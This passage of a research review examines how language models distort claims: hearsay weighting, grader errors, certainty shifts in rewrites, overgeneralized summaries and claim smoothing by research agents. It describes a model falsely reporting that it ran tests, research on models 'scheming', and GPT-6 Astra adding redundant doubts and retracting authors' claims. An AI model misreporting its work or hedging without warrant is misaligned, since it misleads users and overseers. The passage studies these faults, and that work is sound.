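If the speaker is less reliable, and would say it seven times in ten when it is true and three times in ten when it is false, the rise should be only 9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol cut its movement by about a fifth overall, which in this example would mean treating an anonymous stranger as right about nine times in ten. That is generous, but Jhang had no human answers for comparison and does not claim that the models moved too far.

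The uneven discount is more worrying. The three commercial models in the table gave hearsay nearly full weight when it supported the statement, but discounted it more when it opposed the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol cut supporting hearsay by a tenth and opposing hearsay by a third. If the same thing happens in research, a model that favours one explanation might trust an unnamed source more when that source agrees with it. Jhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and the small model OLMo-2 showed the reverse, so the pattern needs another test in a study designed to look for it.

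Models may find it harder to discount a claim from a named expert than one from "someone". In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models cases in which a clinician had made a diagnosis that the patient's findings didn't support. The models had to decide whether a given diagnosis followed from the case, contradicted it or did neither. Their accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, while random guessing would score about 0.33. Yet four of the six scored at least 0.98 when asked directly whether the findings supported the clinician's diagnosis. The exact scores mean little because there were only ten cases and the answer key didn't accept a cautious "neither", but the gap between the two tasks is very large.

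#### When the grader merges them

Language models also grade other models' work, and a grader that fails to distinguish reported claims from facts can spoil an experiment. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip. The experimenter gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as though the error had spread through the team.

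The grader, an older model, had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, which covered even accurate reports of a teammate's mistake, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues had three newer graders label each wrong value as either the agent's own claim or one it attributed to someone else. The rise disappeared when only the agents' own claims were counted, with a difference of −0.02 (95 per cent interval from −0.05 to just above zero). Of 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and none asserted it.

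When the new graders counted every mention of a wrong value, they found a rise of 0.20 in the same messages. So the models could make the distinction, but the first grader's instructions had left it out. Rodrigues withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that errors had spread. No human has checked the new labels yet, and in a later set of trials a small increase appeared or vanished depending on whether a label required one grader or both. A developer who trained a research assistant with the original grader would penalize it for reporting disagreements between its sources.

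### Effects and associations

Researchers who study causal wording often use a four-level scale. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "increases", "leads to", "can reduce" | Coffee reduces the risk of gout. |
| Conditional causal | "may", "might" or "appears to" with a causal verb | Coffee may reduce the risk of gout. |
| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" | Coffee drinking is associated with a lower risk of gout. |
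| None | no relationship stated | Doctors should ask patients about coffee. |

In *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, Wang and Yu (2025) trained a small language model on 3,061 labelled sentences to sort claims this way. It scored 0.89 out of 1 after they merged the two middle levels. They then ran it on the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without deciding who gets a treatment. Less experienced authors and smaller teams used causal wording more often, and higher-ranked journals published less of it.

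The scale mixes claim type with expressed certainty. "Coffee may reduce the risk" is a cautious effect claim, while "Coffee drinking is associated with a lower risk" claims only an association, however confidently the author states it. Wang and Yu merged these two kinds of claim because general readers have trouble telling them apart. That is reasonable in a study of science communication, but it would be a poor choice for training a research assistant, because the model would learn to treat "may cause" and "is associated with" as interchangeable.

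Researchers can use such a scale to detect exaggeration by comparing two texts about the same finding, usually a paper and its press release. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argued that labeling claims true or false misses the subtle changes common in science journalism. Wright instead matched passages that discuss the same information and measured how it changed between them. If "associated with" in the paper becomes "reduces" in the press release, the claim has moved up two levels with no new evidence. The comparison won't catch a causal claim that was already too strong in the paper. For that, someone has to judge whether the study could support it.

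#### Do models know which studies can show an effect?

In principle they do. Jullien and colleagues' benchmark includes a study in which 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine. The model has to decide whether it follows that the drug speeds up healing. The researchers define a treatment's effect as the difference between two averages:

effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

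Y is the outcome, here whether a wound has healed. The first term is the average of Y if every patient got the drug, and the second is the average if none did. The study had no untreated patients, so its data can't be used to estimate the second term. Perhaps 4 of 20 wounds would have healed without the drug, or perhaps 12 would have, in which case the drug slowed healing.

Five of the six models scored 0.95 or more when the researchers asked them directly whether a result like this proves that a drug works, but accuracy on the cases themselves averaged a little under half. In one answer, a model cited the 40 per cent healing rate as evidence "which supports the claim of accelerated healing", while in another answer to the same case, a model rejected the claim because there was no control group.

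The average may understate how well the models did. The printed template for these cases gives "contradiction" as the correct label, but a study without a control group leaves open whether the drug works, and Jullien and colleagues accept that answer as correct in their discussion. If they scored by the template, they marked models wrong for giving it.

Models can also see an effect where there is none when the data include a comparison group. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 lists of patients, each recording who took a medicine and who recovered. In every list the recovery rate was the same with and without the medicine, for instance 40 per cent in both groups. The models rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (none) to 100 (total). The right answer was always 0, but the median ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini,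 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Carro and colleagues describe the scale as running "from 1 to 100" although 0 meant no effect. If the prompts contained the same error, it could explain why the models avoided 0, but not why they chose 76. People also see causes in data like these, but the study had no human group for comparison. All three models are from 2024.

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a task closer to what a research assistant does. The models had to say whether the scientific literature supported each of 17 hypotheses, such as "diabetes causes renal disease", and supply papers if it did. Clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses to be supported. Most of the models accepted all 11, but the models rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones.

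Saying yes every time would have given 11 correct answers out of 17. Six of the models got 12 or 13, one got 14, and GPT-4o got 9, so most barely improved on a rule that needs no medical knowledge. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included an instruction to imagine a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". Real users ask leading questions too, and a good assistant would still have to reject unsupported hypotheses. With only six unsupported hypotheses, though, one different answer changes a model's rejection rate by 17 percentage points.

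These causal tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score much higher. To find out, a developer should run both halves of Jullien and colleagues' design, the direct question about a rule and the task that depends on the same rule without mentioning it. A high score on the direct question shows that the model knows the rule, but when writing a report the model has to apply it without being reminded.

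### Researchers make the same mistake

Models learned much of their causal vocabulary from people, who are often loose with it themselves. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at papers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They compared the wording of each claim with the evidence that the paper's method can provide, using three levels. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the levels are:

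- **Association.** Some pattern of internal activity tends to appear when the model refuses.
- **Intervention.** Changing that activity changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual.** For one particular request that the model answered, a given change would have made it refuse.

In 50 papers, 53.5 per cent of 185 claims used wording that a reader could take as more causal than the method supports. About an eighth of the claims were two levels too high. A typical example is finding that a simple program can read a concept off a model's internal activity, and then writing that the model "encodes" the concept. The finding is an association, and the activity might play no part in what the model does.

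The figure depends on how one reads a few stock phrases. Authors who write "the circuit" may mean only the circuit they found, not that it is the only one. When Joshi and colleagues read such phrases charitably, the share dropped to 47 per cent. Language models did most of the labelling, and they agreed moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People checked the claims from 12 of the papers against the originals. A sound experiment can have a badly worded abstract, so the result doesn't make the papers' findings untrustworthy, as Joshi and colleagues say.

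They treated hedges the opposite way from Wang and Yu. They gave a sentence saying that a model "may encode" a concept the same level as one saying that it "encodes" the concept, because the hedge changes how sure the author sounds but not the type of claim. This is the better rule for a research assistant. It means that a properly hedged claim can count as overreach, although the labellers noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

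### Attribution

Tests of reported or causal claims are fairly easy to write, because test writers can build cases with known answers. Attribution is harder to test because the correct answer is often hard to establish. When a security company's report names the group behind a cyberattack, that is the company's own judgment, so a model that names the same group has shown only that its answer matches the company's. If the attack is famous, the model may also reproduce the name from its training data without using any evidence.

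Language models can already identify whom a text blames. García-Corral (2025), in *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, trained models on headlines about the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Palestine wars. One model decided whether a headline made a causal claim and scored 0.81 out of 1. Another marked the words for the cause and the effect and scored 0.93. In headlines from Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN, Russia consistently appeared as a cause. García-Corral stresses that the models identify what a text claims, whether or not it is true, so they would treat "Autism is caused by vaccines" as a well-formed causal claim.

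The cause-and-effect format also merges two claim types. A headline such as "Russian strike cuts power to Kyiv" identifies who acted and what the act caused. Someone could confirm that a strike caused the blackout without knowing who launched it. A research assistant would need to separate the two claims before rating them.

Security exercises could supply test cases with known answers, because the organizers know which team attacked. A tester could show the model the evidence, then replace malware that only one team uses with a tool that all of them use. The model should then lower its probability that this team was the attacker without changing its probability that an attack occurred.

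### Intent, including the intent of AI systems

The best-known related tests are about belief. In a false-belief task, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and somebody else moves it. The model has to predict where the character will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that language models respond to what characters believe, but do worse than people and fail after small changes to the story.

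Inferring intent requires tracking people's beliefs, including false ones, because what people try to do depends on what they think is true. A burglar who takes a locked box full of old receipts may have been after cash. But a false-belief story includes what the character saw and usually what the character wants, while an investigator has to infer the goal from actions that fit several goals, such as the leaks before the 2016 election. A model could therefore pass every false-belief task and still treat the result of an action as its purpose.

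Researchers disagree about how to handle the same problem when the actor is an AI system. Some describe models as "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape research relied too much on anecdotes, credited the animals too readily with human traits and lacked a strong theory of what it was testing, and they warned against repeating these faults.

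Suppose a model tells its user that it ran some tests when it hadn't. The user can establish from the log that the statement was false, but not whether the model was trying to deceive, had lost track of what it had done, or had produced the sentence that usually comes at the end of a finished job. Looking inside the model gives only limited help. Joshi and colleagues discuss researchers who make a model more polite or more likely to refuse by changing its internal activity. This proves that the researchers can control the behaviour, but not that the model itself uses a matching concept when it decides what to do. The same would be true of an internal change that made the model more honest.

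One reply is that developers can manage without the word "intent". If a model makes false reports mainly when nobody is likely to check, they can predict the problem and guard against it without knowing whether the model intends to deceive. That is enough for the situations they have tested. The intent claim also makes a prediction about new situations, because a model that is trying to hide unfinished work should look for another way once the first is blocked, while a model that merely repeats a stock phrase should not. Testers can block the first way and see whether the model tries another. The result would be better evidence about intent than any single alarming transcript.

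## What happens to a claim's certainty when a model rewrites its source?

A research-assistant model rewrites nearly everything it reads, and a small change of wording can alter how certain a claim sounds or what type of claim it is. Suppose a source on a malware attack at a port says, "Investigators said a rival port may have planted the malware, possibly to copy customer data, and that the cranes slowed down the same week." A model might rewrite this as "A rival port planted malware to copy customer data, slowing the cranes."

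| Source | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Investigators said" | dropped | A reported claim becomes the model's own claim |
| "may have planted" | "planted" | A tentative attribution claim becomes a certain one |
| "possibly to copy" | "to copy" | A guess about intent becomes a plain intent claim |
| "slowed down the same week" | "slowing the cranes" | An occurrence claim becomes an effect claim |

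Restoring "may" before "planted" would make the attribution tentative again, but the rewrite would still include an effect that the investigators never claimed.

Researchers have measured such shifts mainly in science and medicine, so their results cover findings and diagnoses much better than attribution or intent.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, use the term *certainty distortion* for a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that should keep the meaning. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the shift for one text is

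δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The distortion rate is the share of texts for which δ is not zero.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. It could rate one as clearly or slightly more confident, or report no clear difference. They did not try to calculate c itself because programs that score one text at a time proved too coarse. One such program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

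Models that judge pairs can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders. If it picked the same text both times but with different strength, the researchers kept the milder answer. If it picked different texts, which happened in 7 to 18 per cent of the science pairs, they counted a tie.

To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs on the same scale. They agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 out of 1. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's answers and the average of everyone else's. The judge therefore predicts the consensus at least as well as one person does. Because that consensus is weak, the method suits comparisons across hundreds of texts but is unreliable for judging a single sentence.

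Belem and colleagues also built pairs in which the certainty was supposed to stay the same. An earlier version of the judge found a difference in 13 out of 100. Some of those differences may have been real, since people who checked such pairs also disagreed about them. Even so, noise could account for most of a distortion rate near 13 per cent, but not for most of a rate of 50 or 70 per cent.

### How often certainty changed, and in which direction

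Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers picked half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge. The models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them in the style of The New York Times. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, then the number of increases for each decrease.

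| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
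| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of these changes are slight. If only the "clearly more confident" verdicts count, the rates for news-style rewriting drop to between 4.3 and 15.6 per cent, though four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. In a typical case, a finding that happiness after a birth "may be" strongest the first time became "is strongest" in Gemini's paraphrase.

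A hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose, so a tilt towards certainty might only reflect the choice of sources. To test this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models made 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain findings sound more certain, but made only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones sound less certain. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain findings sound more certain still.

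Shortening removes qualifiers, but it doesn't fully explain why models tend to strengthen claims either. Several models strengthened the claim in about half of their news-style rewrites even when the length changed by no more than one word.

#### Repeated rewriting, larger models and whole documents

Each model also paraphrased its own output, for five rounds in all. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With the X-ray sentences, changes kept accumulating, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened rose from 20 per cent after one round to 40 per cent after five. In one chain, a report that there "could be" a little fluid around the lungs became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific ones, so there were more hedges to drop, but the researchers did not establish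 that this caused the difference.

A research assistant may rewrite a source several times, by taking notes, drafting from them and then summarizing the draft. Each change may look harmless compared with the previous version, so the final wording needs checking against the original source.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In news-style rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still reached 69.5 per cent. GPT-5.4, at 46.1 per cent, was no better than the nano version, though it erred in the opposite direction, weakening 31 per cent of the findings and strengthening 15 per cent. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

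The researchers also had models rewrite whole abstracts and X-ray reports, which is closer to what a research assistant does. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims in abstracts, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences changed in certainty. These figures are less reliable than the others because the judge first had to match each claim in the rewrite to one in the source. The researchers tested that procedure on 160 X-ray pairs they constructed, but nobody has compared it with independent human judgments.

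### When a result becomes a general rule

"The treatment worked in these patients" and "the treatment works" can sound equally sure, but the second covers far more people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of change. They looked for three features in the conclusions of summaries:

- **Generics**, which describe a whole category without saying how many members they cover, as in "parental warmth is protective".
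- **Present tense** for results, which extends them beyond the sample that the researchers studied.
- **Advice to act**, such as a recommendation that doctors use a treatment.

Any one of these made a conclusion "generalized". If the summary had one and the source did not, Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralization.

Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. When models were asked simply to summarize them, that number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the figures are evidence that the problem can be severe, but they don't show whether it is still severe in current models.

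The three features also miss some of the worst changes. One abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy reported that "each additional optimal modifiable factor was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of later type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from past to present tense, but replacing "was associated with" with "lowers" also turns a claim of association into an effect claim. Replacing it with "is associated with" would change only the tense, yet the coding would treat the two changes alike.

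In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study shows how far summaries depart from the wording of abstracts, but not which departures are unreasonable. Grawitch also argues that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation, and that abstracts are deliberately cautious, while authors routinely go further in their discussion sections. The first objection is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee say that they did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. "Statins lower cholesterol" is a reasonable generic claim because much evidence supports it. A generic claim in a summary of one small trial lacks such support unless the model finds it elsewhere and cites it.

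The point about abstracts is weaker. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly the main result was claimed in different sections of thousands of papers. In six of eight journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. Authors may speculate more widely in a discussion while hedging the main result more carefully, so Grawitch and Thelwall could both be right. Thelwall used ratings from one model, covered journals from one publisher, and did not compare the ratings with human ones.

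A lost qualifier matters more when writers and readers interpret the unqualified claim differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Laypeople rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. A scientist may write "statins reduce heart attacks" with the limits of the trials in mind, but a reader who doesn't know those limits can't take them into account.

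### Do people do any better?

People also exaggerate research findings, often before a journalist gets involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the press releases about correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper had. Forty per cent of the releases gave stronger or more direct advice, and 36 per cent of those about animals, cells or simulations went further in applying the results to humans.

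When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did as well, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found nearly the same for 2014 and 2015, with 82 per cent when the release overstated the claim and 16 per cent when it did not. The figures don't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an enthusiastic scientist might have overstated the result to both the press office and the reporter. Either way, a research assistant should take the claim from the paper.

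The result for advice did not replicate, and Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may be the reason. Under that definition, if a study links chocolate to better health and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, the warning counts as exaggerated. Peters and Chin-Yee's category of advice to act could have the same weakness.

Two comparisons suggest that the models tested changed the certainty of claims more often than people did. In one, Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in certainty in 23.9 per cent of real news sentences about the scientific findings, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 per cent for the models. However, the journalists were not doing the same task, and the researchers had kept only pairs that matched closely in content, which may have lowered the human figure.

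The other comparison used summaries of medical articles that experts had written for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Their abstract and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* both overstate this as nearly five times the likelihood, because odds grow faster than probabilities. Llama 3.3's odds of generalizing were 39 times those of the original abstracts, but its rate of generalizing, 89 per cent, was only about four and a half times their 20 per cent. The experts are also a demanding standard, and writers in a university press office might have done worse.

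### Newer models can add too much doubt

Later GPT versions went further than GPT-5.4 in weakening findings. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 per cent of the authors' claims and retracted another 7.9 per cent, stating that they did not hold or had not been shown. No other model retracted more than 1 per cent. When asked only to polish the text, GPT-6 Astra added no more unsupported doubts than the authors had.

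Some of the caution was warranted. Two PhD students checked a set of changes that GPT-6 Astra made when prompted to address a reviewer's likely concerns. After comparing them with the full papers, the students agreed that 28 changes to claims were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or were undecided about another 10. The extra qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 they checked, most of them GPT-6 Astra's, they agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

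The models had seen only one paragraph, so they could not take the rest of the paper into account. GPT-6 Astra wrote that some evidence did "not establish the degree of simplification" in a set of summaries, although the paper's readability scores did establish it. A research assistant that has read only an abstract can likewise report evidence as missing when it is in a part of the paper the assistant has not read.

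### Why the shifts happen

Models may change a claim's certainty partly because they have learned to imitate science journalism, which favours firm statements, whenever a task resembles it. This fits the higher distortion in news-style rewriting, where Claude and Gemini often used verbs such as "discovered", but it doesn't explain why plain paraphrasing also changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific findings.

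Preference training is another possible cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, so if raters prefer confident answers, the models learn to sound confident. Belem and colleagues cite evidence of this from question answering, where reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. None of these studies compared the same model's rewriting before and after preference training, which would test this directly. The Claude models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did not generalize significantly more than the abstracts, so if preference training is responsible, the effect must depend on what the raters reward.

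Raters could also reward too much caution. Liao and colleagues had two AI reviewers score the revised paragraphs, then deleted only the unsupported qualifications and had the same reviewers score them again. The overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10, although most of the qualifications the students checked had been redundant. Some of the drop may reflect other content lost in the trimming. Still, training a model on such scores could teach it to hedge unnecessarily.

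A third idea is that models strengthen claims they already believe and weaken those they doubt. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models about each scientific claim and comparing the answers with how the models had changed the claims. The correlation was about −0.1, so the models' prior beliefs, at least as measured by their answers, explain little of the pattern.

### Can a prompt fix it?

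Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science tasks: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together these cut average distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent in paraphrasing and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent in news-style rewriting. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. But a model that strengthens 20 claims in a hundred and weakens another 20 has no average bias and still gives 40 claims the wrong strength.

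Vaguer requests for accuracy can increase overgeneralization. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of generalized conclusions from the medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers compare the increases to people being unable to stop thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to. Another possibility is that the instruction produced longer summaries, with more chances to include a general statement. Neither explanation has been tested.

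Liao and colleagues found that asking for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph had a different effect on GPT-6 Astra. It produced about 80 per cent as many unsupported qualifications as asking for a paragraph that would survive peer review. Asking the model to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants produced fewer, but still far more than asking it to polish the text. So developers can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on its successor, or even change its behaviour in the same direction.

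The evidence is also mixed on whether making the output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word, which is equivalent, increased distortion in every model. The two teams used different models and measured different things.

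Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any rewrite that changes the certainty. This would catch the changes in the port sentence, but it would also preserve any exaggeration already in the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that models could detect spin in the abstracts of cancer research when asked to look for it, yet carried it over into plain-language summaries. If an abstract claims that a drug "improves survival" but the trial's results could easily be due to chance, a research assistant should report both the claim and the weakness of the evidence.

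## What happens when a model combines many sources into one conclusion?

A model can report every source accurately and still reach a conclusion that none of them supports. Suppose people in a town fall ill, and a research-assistant model writes, "The hacking group's attack on the water company made 60 people ill," with three citations. In this invented case, five things have to be true:

| What has to be true | Claim type | Source | Probability, if the rows above are true |
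|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changed the settings of a pump in May | occurrence | the water company's log | 0.95 |
| A known hacking group was attacking water companies in the region | attribution | a security firm's report | 0.90 |
| Water with too little chlorine made 60 people ill | effect | a health agency's investigation | 0.90 |
| This group changed the pump's settings | attribution | none | 0.50 |
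| The change lowered the chlorine | effect | none | 0.30 |

The chance that all three sourced statements are true is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77. The chance that the model's sentence is true is 0.77 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.12. Someone who checks the citations one at a time will find sources for the intruder, the hacking group and the 60 sick people, and no document that contradicts the sentence. To see the problem, they have to ask which source connects the group to the pump and which connects the pump to the chlorine.

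*Smoothing* is drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole supports. It can happen even when the model preserves each source's level of certainty, because the error is in how the model combines the sources.

### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, introduce SmoothScore, a method for measuring claim smoothing. Language models carry out every step. GPT-5 gives the final score, and the smaller GPT-5 mini does the rest.

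1. A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and stated limits.
2. Two separate searches go through the full text of the documents the report cites. One collects evidence for the conclusion. The other is sceptical, and collects findings that contradict or limit the conclusion, or that show an alternative working well.
3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that each document deals with, then merges the lists. For the water company, the aspects might be who changed the pump and what lowered the chlorine.
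4. The model files each piece of evidence under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours.
5. A judge reads the conclusion alongside the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 to 5, according to the smallest change that would make it faithful.

| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope, the comparison or the stated cause |
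| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim materially smoothed at 3 or higher and severely smoothed at 4 or 5.

The judge doesn't score a claim simply by counting the evidence for and against it. One report predicted that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The searches found 61 items supporting this prediction and 77 sceptical of it, yet the claim scored 2. Most of the objections were about cases where the method works badly or other methods work well, and a method can be mainstream without being best everywhere.

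### How much seven systems smoothed

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. The table covers the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Mean score | Materially smoothed (%) | Severely smoothed (%) | Cited pages opened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
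| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2 | 11.6 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4 | 35.3 | unknown |

The other three sets gave similar results. Sol's rate of material smoothing stayed between 25 and 27 per cent, and Gemini's between 85 and 93 per cent. Gemini also used the most documents, about 39 per report on these questions against about 10 for Sol. Systems that cited more tended to smooth more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. So a long list of sources probably isn't the cause, and capping the number of citations probably wouldn't help much.

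Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same score 58 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96 per cent of the time. The judge agreed with one of them nearly as often, at 56 and 93 per cent. Agreement beyond chance was moderate to good, though the paper is inconsistent about the figure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure for the two researchers is 0.71 in the tables and 0.64 in the appendix text.

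The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The annotator agreed with the judge on only 62 per cent of the claims that the judge considered materially smoothed. The judge also found larger differences between systems than the annotator did. On these 73 claims, the judge put Gemini Deep Research 1.33 points above Luna, while the annotator put it 0.75 points above. Two other language models, from Google and Anthropic, gave higher scores throughout but ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order. This eases the concern that the main judge, an OpenAI model, favoured the two systems that did best, which OpenAI also makes.

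Singha Roy and colleagues separately tested whether SmoothScore's searches found the right evidence, because human scores can't show this. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports, then graded the revisions against lists of points that experts thought a good answer should contain. Without new material, the scores rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points. With the evidence from the searches, they rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, slightly more than with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long.

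### Three patterns

*Unsupported composition* means joining separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report listed three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run, followed by the claim that using them together "ensures" that huge models stay fast. There was evidence that each technique can cut costs in some settings, but none about the three together. Each also has running costs of its own, so the savings might not add up. The claim about the water company has the same fault.

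*Scope expansion* turns a result from particular conditions into a general rule. In one claim that scored 4, a report said that image-recognition models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Some of these models had done well with less training computation in particular comparisons, but they are often as large as their rivals or larger, and they can be more prone to overfitting when data are scarce.

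*Premature closure* is treating an open problem as solved. For example, hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, but this works less well when their patients differ. In a claim that scored 5, one report said that a new technique "fundamentally resolves" that problem while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited research showed that the technique reduces the problem, but that performance still gets worse as the hospitals' data diverge and attacks on privacy remain possible.

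The user's question can also encourage smoothing. If a user asks which of two approaches is more promising and why, a model may pick one and leave out whatever favours the other. A user who asks "Who hacked the water company, and what harm did it do?" creates a similar risk by assuming that there was an attacker and that the attack did harm.

### Reading the sources and knowing what to do with them

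A model that reads only a search snippet can't report qualifications that appear elsewhere on the page. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited and worked mostly from snippets, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, though this figure may understate how much it read. Anthropic's search tool returns encrypted results, so the researchers could count the full pages Sonnet fetched but not how much text came with the search results.

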